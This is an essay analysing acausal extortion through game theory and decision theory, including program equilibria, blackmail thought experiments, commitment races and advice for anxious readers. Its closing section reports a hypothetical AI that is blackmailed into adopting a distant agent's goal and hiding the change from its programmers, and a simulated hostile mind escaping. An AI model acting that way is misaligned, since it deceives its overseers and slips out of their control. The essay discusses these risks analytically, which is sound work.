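The knowledge that Brown lacks is easier to describe for computer programs. In a program game, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs the player's move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate. Neither can do better with a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it.

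Tennenholtz proved that program games have a very wide range of equilibria. Programs can sustain any outcome that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as their best response would earn if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

That range includes successful extortion. Suppose Alice's program decides whether to press the button and Bob's decides whether to pay her $1,000. Alice can leave Bob with nothing, but Bob can't leave her with less than her $10,000, because she can choose not to press the button. If he pays and she doesn't press, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. Each has more than the other could force them down to, so this outcome can be an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, her program presses the button unless his is exactly the paying program, and his pays only if hers is exactly the one that would press. Bob can read her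 code and see that refusing would trigger the button, so she can't bluff.

But it can also be an equilibrium for Bob to keep his money and Alice not to press the button, because he has $10,000 and she has at least her minimum (own illustration, using Baumann's figures). Perfect knowledge of each other's code makes a threat credible, but it doesn't determine whether the target gives in.

Comparing source code is also fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that two slightly different versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other. Agents that have never been in contact could hardly expect to have written the same program.

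A program called FairBot cooperates, roughly, if it can prove that the other program will. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let *x* be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of *x*, each would have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and *x* would be true. The programs can prove this by examining the code. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true, then one can prove *x*. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Andrew Critch's 2019 paper deals with programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, and he cites it in *acausal normalcy* as a less simple alternative to Payor's Lemma.

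If a target complied only after proving that the threatener would punish a refusal, and its proofs were sound, it would never fall for a bluff, so *f* would be zero. But finding the proof may be impossible. Cooper and colleagues note that it can be very hard to prove anything about a program that is difficult to interpret, such as a large neural network, and Brown doesn't even have Green's code.

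Programs can also predict each other by simulation, which requires running the other program but not understanding how it works. If each always simulated the other, neither would finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating anything further, so every program above it in the chain cooperates too. If ε is 5 percent, the chain contains 20 programs on average (own illustration).

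Simulation becomes harder with more players. A program that simulates two opponents starts almost two new simulations on average, each of which starts almost two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Distant agents that can't communicate would have trouble finding a random sequence to share.

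One example is a three-player game in which the first player has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If the first player simulates one of them at random and sees it defect, the first player can't tell whether that player defected first or was retaliating against the third. A punisher that relies on simulations may therefore not know whom to punish, even if it is willing to accept a loss in order to punish.

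*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. In the equilibria it describes for cases where this loss is small, the first player simulates only some of the time, and the simulated player departs gradually from its baseline behaviour as the loss grows. For threats, this suggests that the threatener would sometimes bluff and the target would sometimes check. But Brown can't simulate Green at all, so Green has no reason to fear that Brown will check.

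If Yudkowsky's argument works, it works because people know too little. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI. Two AIs that could read or run each other's code would resemble the players in a program game much more than Brown and Green do.

### Whether a crude model is enough

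The worried user in the 2026 debate doubted that a target needs a detailed model, and compared the threat to Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to also take an open box containing $1,000. If the prediction is right with probability *a*, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000*a* dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000. Taking only the closed box is therefore better if *a* is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss (own illustration, assuming the player follows a logical decision theory and cares only about the money).

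In the user's comparison, the person thinking about the AI is the predictor and the AI is the player. Not carrying out the punishment is like taking the extra $1,000. A commenter on Raemon's post made a similar point, asking why an AI wouldn't punish people if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate.

The threatener's condition partly supports them. Suppose an AI values a person's compliance 1,000 times as much as not having to carry out one punishment, and about half of all targets expect punishment. With the other figures as before, punishing pays if *t* exceeds *f* by about 0.4 percentage points (own illustration). Yudkowsky's demand for very strong knowledge is therefore too strict for a threatener with this much to gain, since a slight ability to tell real threateners from bluffers would be enough.

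But a person can predict an AI accurately without that ability. Suppose nine out of ten AIs never punish anyone, and Brown always predicts that an AI won't punish him. He is right 90 percent of the time, which is far better than Newcomb's predictor needs to be. Yet *t* and *f* are both zero, because he would make the same prediction about an AI that did punish people (own illustration).

A correlation between people's fear and punishment doesn't give an agent that follows a logical decision theory a reason to punish, either. Perhaps harsh societies tend to produce both frightened people and punitive AIs. People would then expect punishment more often in the societies where it was coming. But their fear still wouldn't depend on the AI's decision, so the AI would gain no compliance by punishing them.

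The worried user's April post tries to supply the missing connection by arguing that Brown doesn't need to understand most of the AI's mind, because only a small part of it would affect whether it punishes him. That part might be the argument for punishing people, which Brown can follow. Similarly, a child who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can predict what any working calculator will show without knowing anything about its circuits.

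The post also considers whether the AI could bluff by working through the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignoring the result. It accepts that this might work for some agents. But it argues that if an AI that follows a logical decision theory can rightly ignore the argument, the argument was never sound, and the person who accepted it made a mistake.

That reply doesn't help the threat much. If Brown has made a mistake, the AI loses nothing and still benefits from anything he does out of fear. The calculator is also a poor comparison in one respect, because whether the AI should punish people depends on whether their predictions reflect its decision, while the answer to 7 × 8 doesn't depend on anybody's predictions. The post acknowledges that "yes" and "no" might both be self-confirming answers, as paying and refusing both were for Alice and Bob. If so, following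 the argument doesn't show Brown which answer the AI has reached, and he would still need the detailed knowledge that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

### How small the chance could be

Another participant in the 2026 debate told the worried user that anybody who hadn't done something resembling mathematics was nowhere near able to tell a real threat from a pretence, and that the AI would know this and save its resources. The participant recalled an earlier argument in which somebody suggested that a superintelligence might still punish people even if there was only a small chance that doing so was worthwhile. This person asked whether the AI could really get that probability below something like one in 10<sup>24</sup>. According to the participant, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, replied, "Flatly: yes."

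The story is second-hand, and the participant's retelling doesn't make it entirely clear which probability Soares meant. If he meant the difference between *t* and *f*, the AI's threat would make sense only if it valued Brown's compliance more than 10<sup>24</sup> times as much as avoiding one punishment (own illustration, with the other figures as before). Even a threatener with a universe to gain might not meet that condition, since one person probably has very little influence over whether it gets that universe.

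The figure is so tiny because the AI would know Brown had no way of telling what it would do. That is a good reason to think the difference is extremely small, and perhaps exactly zero, but the participant gives no calculation for the figure. The worried user also had no calculation behind the 0.1 or 1 percent chance that complying or refusing makes a significant difference.

A credible threat could also work against the AI. If people could tell that a future AI meant to punish them, some might comply, while others might try harder to stop anybody from building it. If the second group had more influence, punishing people would leave the AI worse off even if it took no resources.

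### Punishing in only a few worlds

The April post also suggests how an AI that exists in many possible worlds could spend fewer resources on punishment. It could punish people only in worlds with some rare, random feature. It would then have a policy of punishing refusals without having to carry out the punishment in most worlds.

In the earlier example, Brown faces a 0.9 chance of punishment if the agent exists, and the leverage is 9. Because he would lose only 5 by complying, the agent could cut the chance to just over 0.5 and still give him a reason to comply, assuming he knows the policy. The agent's expected loss per target would fall from 6.3 to about 3.5. Below 0.5, Brown would do better to refuse (own illustration).

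To punish people more rarely than that, the agent has to threaten something worse. With a penalty 1,000 times as severe, a chance of 1 in 2,000 is roughly enough. If the resources needed rise in proportion to the severity, the agent still loses 3.5 per target. If the worse punishment takes no more resources, the loss falls to 0.0035 (own illustration). The suggestion therefore depends on more severe punishments taking few extra resources. This is possible for an agent that runs copies, since making an experience worse may take no more computing power.

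Even then, targets have to be able to tell a policy of punishing 1 in 2,000 refusals from a policy of punishing none. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. Suppose a robot plays rock-paper-scissors at random. One kind of simulation reveals only that it plays each move a third of the time. The other predicts its exact move, so an opponent can beat it every time. Brown would need only the first kind to judge the agent's threat, because his leverage depends on the odds of punishment, not on what the agent does in a particular world.

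If he could only simulate the agent and watch, he would have to run the simulation 2,000 times on average to see one punishment. If he could run it just once, his chance of seeing a punishment would be *q* for a real threatener and zero for a bluffer. If he complied only after seeing one, making punishment rarer would reduce the agent's gain in compliance along with its losses, so the agent would get no better value from its threat (own illustration).

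A target who could read the agent's code wouldn't have this difficulty, because even a very rare punishment would be in the program. But the worried user's other reply was that a crude model of the agent is enough, and a crude model is the least likely to show whether the agent punishes one in 2,000 refusals or none.

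## Refusing threats as a policy

A target who evaluates each threat separately has to judge whether the threatener exists, what it wants and whether it would really punish him. Brown can't judge these things reliably, but he could instead decide in advance never to do anything merely because a distant agent might punish him for not doing it.

### Refusing without knowing the demand

Brown has to know whether Green wants the dam in order to comply with her. He can refuse without knowing this, because he only has to do what he would have done, given his own goals, if the threat had never occurred to him. If Green can predict that he will refuse, she expects no additional compliance from threatening him. *D* in the threatener's condition is then zero, so *DG* is also zero, however much she would have valued his help.

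The same is true of an agent who opposes the dam, and of one whose demand Brown could never have guessed. A single policy of refusal deals with all of them, so he doesn't first have to compare their probabilities precisely. Reversing a demand changes neither the strength of the threat nor the effectiveness of refusing it.

Refusing a threat doesn't require doing the opposite of what the agent wants. If Brown reliably did the opposite of any demand, an agent who opposed the dam could get its way by demanding under threat that he support it. He would also have to know the demand to do the opposite. If Brown already wants the dam, he can keep supporting it, and Green gains nothing by threatening him because she already had his support.

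A policy of refusing threats doesn't protect Brown from an agent that enjoys punishing people, since that agent never needed his compliance. An extorter might also punish people for having the policy. But if it does this to make them give up the policy, that is another threat with a different demand, and Brown can refuse it in the same way.

### A blackmailer who cannot back down

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, test the idea on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, doing $1,000,000 of damage to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She is a perfect predictor and doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts the victim will pay.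 The program then sends the victim a letter.

The paper compares three victims. Carl follows causal decision theory. When the letter arrives, the program is already running, so he pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Eve follows evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed. Learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused, so she pays too. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so it is safe to blackmail them. Both would willingly pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

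Fiona follows functional decision theory, so she considers what would happen under each answer her decision procedure could give to such a letter. If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would almost certainly foresee this and run the program, and Fiona would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", the blackmailer would foresee that and leave her alone. Fiona therefore refuses, and the blackmailer does not send the letter.

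The program punishes Fiona automatically if she refuses, so nobody has to decide to follow through. Her refusal still works because the blackmailer must first decide whether to start the program. A distant agent that might not carry out its punishment makes a weaker threat.

Fiona can refuse even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects 0.09 percent of refusers to pay. Refusing then loses Fiona $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so she refuses even after receiving the letter. If the error rate were 0.11 percent, refusing would lose her $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011 percent, apparently by mistake, since the two choices are equal at 0.1 percent.) Whether functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat therefore depends on how often a refusal fails to prevent it.

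Evidential decision theory has a further weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether it is true and sends her a letter in only two cases: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and won't pay. If she follows evidential decision theory, she pays, because once she has the letter, paying means that she has no termites. If she follows causal or functional decision theory, she refuses, because paying has no effect on the termites. If 1 percent of houses are infested, people who pay receive the letter 99 percent of the time and lose $990 on average, and they have termites just as often as people who refuse (own illustration). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues that evidential and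 causal decision theory each face counterexamples that functional decision theory avoids.

The predictor who sends the letter has no power over the termites, so he isn't threatening Eve. She pays him because paying is evidence that she has no termites. A person frightened of a distant agent could make the same mistake by doing what the agent seems to want because having done it would be reassuring, even though it wouldn't make punishment any less likely.

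### "You are being blackmailed"

Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal, objects to this advice in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers demanding hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, both suffer, so he will pay if he is rational, and Stormy knows this. He would therefore be safer if people knew he was irrational. Most decision theorists conclude that it can be better to be irrational, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing is the rational choice.

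Schwarz then considers a lower price, where someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. It may be true that a different sort of person would probably never have received the demand, but this victim has, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

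The two sides also measure success differently. Suppose a million people always pay, a million always refuse, and the blackmailer mispredicts 0.09 percent of the refusers. The payers lose $1,000 each. Of the refusers, 900 lose $1,000,000 each and the rest lose nothing, so their average loss is $900. Refusers therefore do slightly better overall, but among people who have received the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each (own illustration, using the paper's figures).

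One commenter told Schwarz that if the blackmailer never errs, no one who refuses blackmail would receive the letter, and that if she rarely errs, too few of them would receive it to change the overall result. Schwarz replied that he had meant the second case, and agreed that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average. But he thinks the right test of a theory is whether it gives good results across many decision problems, however people came to face them.

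Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. They accept that no theory is safe from someone who punishes its followers just for following it. Schwarz answers that they have no independent account of which problems are fair.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one, and she explained this in a note. If the predictor had expected the person to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Under functional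 decision theory, the person should take the left box, because a procedure that chooses left will almost always face no bomb and save $100. MacAskill thinks that under any plausible theory, a person who is certain of the outcomes should choose the best one, whereas under functional decision theory she should choose the box that she knows will kill her.

Abram Demski, replying below the post, defends the recommendation by judging each policy on the odds before anyone reads the note. By that standard, taking the left box loses only once in a trillion trillion cases. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then calls it a bad bet. Another commenter considers a version in which the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, so the person can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she will take the right box,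 because her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and taking the left box could kill her if she is real. The commenter argues that updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because it makes an agent care about its copies.

I would not expect either side to persuade the other about the bomb, but its importance for acausal extortion is limited.

Schwarz's victim holds a letter and MacAskill's chooser can see the bomb, so both know that the prediction has already gone against them. Because a distant agent sends no letter, Brown never learns that Green has threatened him despite his policy, and as far as he knows, the policy has worked.

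MacAskill also suggests a way to keep causal decision theory without becoming an easy victim. He argues that the theory can be applied separately to acts and to characters. Paying may be the right act once the demand has arrived, while the right sort of person to be is one who refuses, because other people can often tell what someone is like. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see both himself and Stormy ruined than pay her, then he should refuse according to causal decision theory, and Stormy leaves him alone.

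So the critics also see the value of being someone who refuses threats. MacAskill's reason applies if Brown's character can affect who threatens him, as it might with a future agent who reads about him, but not to an agent in another branch, which he can't causally affect. But if Brown follows causal decision theory, he is vulnerable to that agent only when he fears he is a copy and thinks he knows the demand.

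Pride would help him even then. With the earlier figures, the leverage is 9 and he loses 5 by complying, so complying leaves him better off by 4. He should refuse if he would dislike giving in by more than 4. Carl would have to value his pride at more than $999,000 to refuse the mechanical blackmailer (own illustration).

### How firm a refusal has to be

sisyphus doubted that people could keep such a resolution, at least on every branch. But a threatener needs more than an occasional success. Suppose it always punishes refusal and never punishes compliance, and nobody would do what it wants unprompted. If a share *s* of targets comply, it gains *sG* per target and loses *K*(1 − *s*) on punishments. The threat pays only if

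*s* > *K*/(*G* + *K*)

With *G* at 50 and *K* at 10, the threshold is one in six, so a target who would give in one time in ten is not worth threatening, even though his resolve is imperfect. If a tenth of targets would have complied without a threat, the threshold rises to one in four. The mechanical blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she has to be more than 99.9 percent sure of payment. A victim who would refuse about one time in a thousand would deter her (own illustration).

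Branches don't change this result, because the threatener should weight each branch by its measure. If the branches where Brown gives in make up a billionth of the total measure, *s* is one in a billion.

The objection is much more serious if punishment takes very few resources. Suppose, for illustration, that the threatener values compliance a million times as much as avoiding one punishment. The threat is then profitable if the chance of compliance is above about one in a million. An agent that can run copies with few resources, and hopes to gain a universe, might be in this position. No human can promise to refuse that reliably, so imperfect refusal alone would not make the threat unprofitable.

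But that one person in a million has to do what the agent wants, and do it because the agent would really punish a refusal. Suppose one person in a thousand gives in to fear, and one in a thousand of those picks the act the agent wants. Then one person in a million complies, which only just reaches the threshold. If 99 percent of those who comply would have been just as frightened of a bluffer, really punishing people gains the agent only one extra complier in 100 million, and it loses about a hundred times more by punishing than it gains (own illustration). Weak resolve therefore helps an extorter much less when its targets don't know the demand and can't detect a bluff.

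How the formula applies also depends on whom the threatener can predict. If Green can predict Brown individually, his own chance of giving in affects whether she threatens him. If she knows only how people in general behave, she will threaten everyone or no one, and he may suffer because other people comply. When 20 percent of targets comply and the threshold is one in six, one more refuser makes almost no difference to her decision.

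MacAskill raises a similar problem for functional decision theory. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to make one choice and the English another. It isn't running anything like an individual's decision procedure, so the theory should treat the correlation as merely statistical. Demski replies that there may still be a partial connection. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of the same childhood fairy tale, one of them can consider what would happen if all of that tenth chose differently.

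The reply suggests how Brown's refusal could matter even to a threatener who has never modelled him. Suppose 20 percent of people comply, and a quarter of those reason as he does. If that reasoning leads to refusal, compliance falls to 15 percent and the threat is no longer worth making (own illustration). But the theory gives no way to identify the people who reason as he does. MacAskill goes further and doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it is doing the same calculation depends on what the sign means there. Demski accepts that this is a big challenge. The extorter faces it too, because she also needs a connection between Brown's decision and her own.

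For people who can't establish such a connection, refusing threats is partly a public service. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that threats are pointless in a population that never gives in and quickly punishes extorters, but that individuals may leave preventing extortion to others. This temptation is less of a problem with distant agents, because a person who has no idea what the demand is can usually refuse it by carrying on as before, without sacrificing anything.

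### Who commits first

Refusal protects Brown only from a threatener who takes his policy into account. Green might commit to punishing every refusal without considering whether he is the sort of person who gives in. If he knows about this commitment and what she wants, he has a reason to comply.

Suppose that a threatener certainly exists, always follows through, and makes a demand that Brown knows. With probability *u*, it threatens him whatever his policy is. Otherwise, it threatens him only if it predicts that he will comply. He loses 5 if he always complies, but if he always refuses, he loses 10,000 with probability *u* and nothing otherwise. Refusing is therefore better only if *u* is below 1 in 2,000 (own illustration). Fiona's break-even point of 0.1 percent comes from the same calculation, the loss from complying divided by the penalty. The larger the penalty, the more reliably threateners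 must respond to a policy of refusal for refusing to be worthwhile.

This argument for complying depends on Brown knowing the demand. If he doesn't, he can't secure his safety by giving up 5, and a threatener that ignores his policy is a risk he faces whatever he decides. Ignoring people's policies also hurts the threatener, because it can no longer avoid the cost of punishing people who were never going to give in. With the earlier figures, it still loses money unless more than one target in six complies.

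Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* describes the wider contest. It concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody bullied them into their present options. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does.

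If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely, but have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain. Each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, so when they meet, their commitments force them into war. They could have avoided this by thinking for longer, but each had an incentive to commit before it understood the consequences. A policy of refusing threats carries the same danger if it is too broad, because an agent that treats every hard bargain as extortion will also turn down fair trades.

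"First" in these races depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own, not on clock time. This favours Brown over Green in one respect, because he can't observe her actions and so can't learn of her commitment. Baumann reports an argument that being worse at prediction can be an advantage for this reason. If an AI can predict a human perfectly but the human can't predict the AI, only the human can make a commitment that the other side can verify.

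He could lose this advantage by persuading himself that she must have committed. That belief would have the same effect on him as seeing her commit, whether or not she had.

Agents that can read each other's code have no such protection, and nobody has a settled solution for them. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. That left the more modest claim that if both sides race to commit and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal might keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

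Kokotajlo once resolved to follow an updateless policy from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to it. People's inability to make perfect commitments makes them easier to extort, but it also lets them correct mistakes. The threshold calculation suggests that Brown could get much of the benefit of an unbreakable vow from a strong habit of refusing, which he could still revise for good reasons.

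### Threats made for an audience

Someone known to refuse threats isn't always safe in ordinary life. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one refuses, the extorter can punish that person to show the other nineteen that the threat is serious. The extorter might even prefer one refusal and nineteen prompt payments to twenty grudging payments.

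A distant agent has no such audience, but reasoning alone could have a similar effect. If Green spared people she knew to be firm refusers, her other targets would have a reason to become firm refusers too. She might therefore prefer a policy of carrying out the threat against every refuser. Suppose a tenth of her targets are firm refusers and the rest comply. Sparing the refusers would save her an average of 1 per target, but she would lose more than that if it led more than 2 percent of all targets to stop complying (own illustration, with *G* at 50 and *K* at 10).

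Refusing a threat does not necessarily remove everything the threatener could gain. If Brown refuses, Green can't gain anything from him, but she could still gain from other targets by punishing him. This gives her a reason to punish him only if the other targets can tell whether she makes exceptions. To tell that, they would need to know even more about her policy than they would to distinguish a real threatener from a bluffer.

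The incentives reverse when many threateners face a single target. Armstrong's example is a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Giving in to one group would encourage the others, so the government has a reason to hold out even if it suffers great losses, and the terrorists have no other targets to impress. Baumann points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost a victim far more than $10,000 if it leads to further demands. If yielding to Green exposed Brown to nine more agents with demands of the same size, Brown would lose 50 in total by complying, well above the leverage of 9 that made a single demand worth meeting (own illustration).

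Brown's situation has features of both cases, since there may be many distant agents, each with many targets. Armstrong finds this combination hard to predict because several patterns of threatening and resisting can be stable. With distant agents, however, an act of compliance doesn't become public. They have to predict what Brown would do, so a continuing disposition to give in, rather than a past act of compliance, invites further threats. Someone who once acted out of fear of such an agent can still refuse later, and an accurate predictor would take his change of mind into account.

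## Keeping distant agents out of one's reasoning

If Brown has a policy of refusing Green, he still has to think about her enough to notice that he is refusing her. He might be able to avoid even that. Unlike a kidnapper, who can call the family again if the first call fails, Green can influence Brown only through his own reasoning about her. If he never reasons about her, she gains nothing by threatening him.

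### Why knowing about the threat might be dangerous

As sisyphus argued, a person becomes worth threatening only by learning about acausal extortion. Yudkowsky had already given advice based on the same idea in his 2010 comment on Roko's post, before he banned the subject. He told readers not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail them, because only that could give such an agent a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough detail to do it, and he wasn't sure that he did himself. By 2014 he thought that nobody on Earth did. The warning still makes sense as a precaution, even though people probably couldn't do what it warned against, if they have nothing to gain by trying.

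If Green spares people who have never thought about her, anyone who begins to suspect that she exists has a reason to stop thinking about her. She could try to prevent this by also punishing people who deliberately stop. But Brown would have to think about her further to work out that she had such a rule, so the rule can't influence him if he has already stopped.

Other people's ignorance can even protect those who do understand. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that punishing refusals gains Green 10 and loses her 6.3 on average for each person who can predict her perfectly. If only one person in a hundred can do so, and she can't tell which, punishing everybody who refuses gains her 0.1 per target and loses her about 8 (own illustration, assuming that a tenth of the others do what she wants anyway).

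A participant in the 2026 LessWrong debate similarly argued that acausal extortion doesn't work because few people let themselves become targets. To become one, a person would have to spend a lot of time working out who might want to extort them, for no good reason. The participant admitted that this argument doesn't help somebody "neurotically committed" to becoming a target.

### How much understanding is enough

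A person may know only the general idea of acausal extortion, know what a particular agent demands, or be able to tell whether that agent would really punish a refusal. Only the last gives the agent a reason to punish instead of bluffing. The table compares three people using the earlier figures, which are made up for illustration and assume that expecting punishment raises a person's chance of complying from 10 to 30 percent.

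| | Expects punishment from a real threatener | Expects punishment from a bluffer | Threatener's gain from really punishing | Threatener's loss from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has never heard of the idea | 0% | 0% | 0 | 8.1 |
| Has read about it and is frightened | 50% | 50% | 0 | 7.2 |
| Can predict the agent well | 90% | 10% | 8 | 6.5 |

The frightened reader complies twice as often as someone who has never heard of the idea, so the agent benefits from the fear. But it gets that benefit whether or not it punishes anyone. A vague idea can therefore leave people worse off by frightening them into giving things up, even though it gives a distant agent no reason to harm them.

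If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, punishing becomes worthwhile for the agent when the person judges it correctly about 83 percent of the time. An agent that valued compliance much more would need far less accuracy, but the person's expectations would still have to reflect its actual decision to some extent.

A commenter on Raemon's post also distinguished understanding a decision theory from implementing it. Someone can explain updateless decision theory in detail and still make choices exactly as before. Such a person might correctly predict that an agent would punish a refusal and refuse anyway, in which case the agent gains nothing from the prediction.

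Another commenter had worried about acausal extortion for about ten months, and mainly feared having already thought about it in too much detail. The commenter had imagined an AI, an alien or a human and some of its characteristics "in a kind of general way". That is much closer to the frightened reader in the table than to the accurate predictor. Yudkowsky's advice could easily make such worries worse, because nobody has said how much detail is enough, and people can't undo what they have already thought.

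### What LessWrong's moderators advise

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, also thinks people should stop thinking about acausal extortion if it distresses them, but mostly for a different reason. About one worried newcomer a month writes in, and Raemon finds that "no amount of explanation is really satisfying" to them. They keep wondering whether they have misunderstood something and are still vulnerable. Raemon suspects that many of them are in an anxiety loop that further study keeps going.

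Raemon suggests that these readers consider several explanations of their own behaviour. They may be responding in proportion to an important question, or they may just find it interesting. But their fear may also have become self-sustaining, or they may have already been anxious and fixed on this subject. Raemon thinks the last two are more likely for people in distress, but admits that it is hard for people to tell which explanation applies to them.

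The practical suggestions are to sleep, exercise, eat well and spend time with friends. Someone who struggles to exercise could start with a ten-minute walk. Raemon also recommends asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. People with persistent, intrusive worries might see a therapist, or ask a psychiatrist about depression and anxiety. Raemon guesses that one of these conditions is relevant for more than 30 percent of people who have been anxious about the subject for over a month. One commenter added that the therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade.

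This advice comes from the experience of a moderator, Raemon, rather than from a study. Raemon writes "I don't actually know what empirically works" and had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. The sample is also skewed, because people who felt better after reading an explanation had less reason to write to the moderators. Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live with it calmly, but they may never have been frightened by it. The suggestions still seem sensible, since rest and company would help a worried person even if the theory behind the worry were correct.

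Raemon also argues that acausal extortion is either a real risk, in which case thinking about it is dangerous, or not a real risk, in which case worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out one of Raemon's own hypotheses, that the risk is real and people can do something practical about it. Someone who suspects that has a reason to keep thinking until they find out what to do. The gap matters less if the best response is to refuse, because refusing requires little knowledge of the threatener.

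One commenter complained that distressed readers would be indignant at being told to move on without hearing why the threat fails, and that calming somebody down isn't an argument. The worried user in the 2026 debate had read the post and was not reassured. But the same commenter thought that nobody has a conclusive argument, because the question is still open. The commenter's preferred reason to move on was that many important questions aren't worth an individual's time because nobody knows how to make progress on them.

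Raemon accepted part of the complaint, conceding that arguments that AI might kill everyone are probably just as bewildering at first as arguments about acausal extortion. Raemon thinks people should face the arguments about AI and then do whatever seems right. The post doesn't explain how a newcomer could tell which of the two kinds of argument to face. For acausal extortion, someone could at least check whether another hour of thought could reveal a particular agent's demand. If it couldn't, that hour won't help them decide what to do.

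### An AI that doesn't think about aliens

Yudkowsky has proposed a similar restriction for AI systems. He thinks a first advanced AI should not model distant civilisations at all unless its designers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. One danger he lists is blackmail, in which the AI imagines a distant agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and concludes that this agent will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The AI might also imagine a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the imagined mind finds a way to act in the world. It could also create simulated people who suffer while it tries to work out what an alien society is like.

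Yudkowsky knew of no task for a limited AI that requires thinking about distant superintelligences, so the restriction seemed to limit its usefulness very little. He acknowledged that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally start thinking about them, for instance when asking why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations. Its designers would then have to suppress a question it had good reasons to ask.

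Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He argued that a concern needs unusually solid support if most AI researchers will dismiss it as crazy. Poorly supported ones give people a reason to ignore strange concerns that are correct, and to dismiss everyone who works on AI safety. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't start with this problem when talking to sceptics. But he had in mind a very powerful AI whose goals keep it from using most of its abilities, and which contains something smaller and hostile without those limits. Christiano's objection is a good reason not to put the problem at the top of a list, but it doesn't show that the problem can't arise. It is also more about simulated minds escaping than about blackmail.

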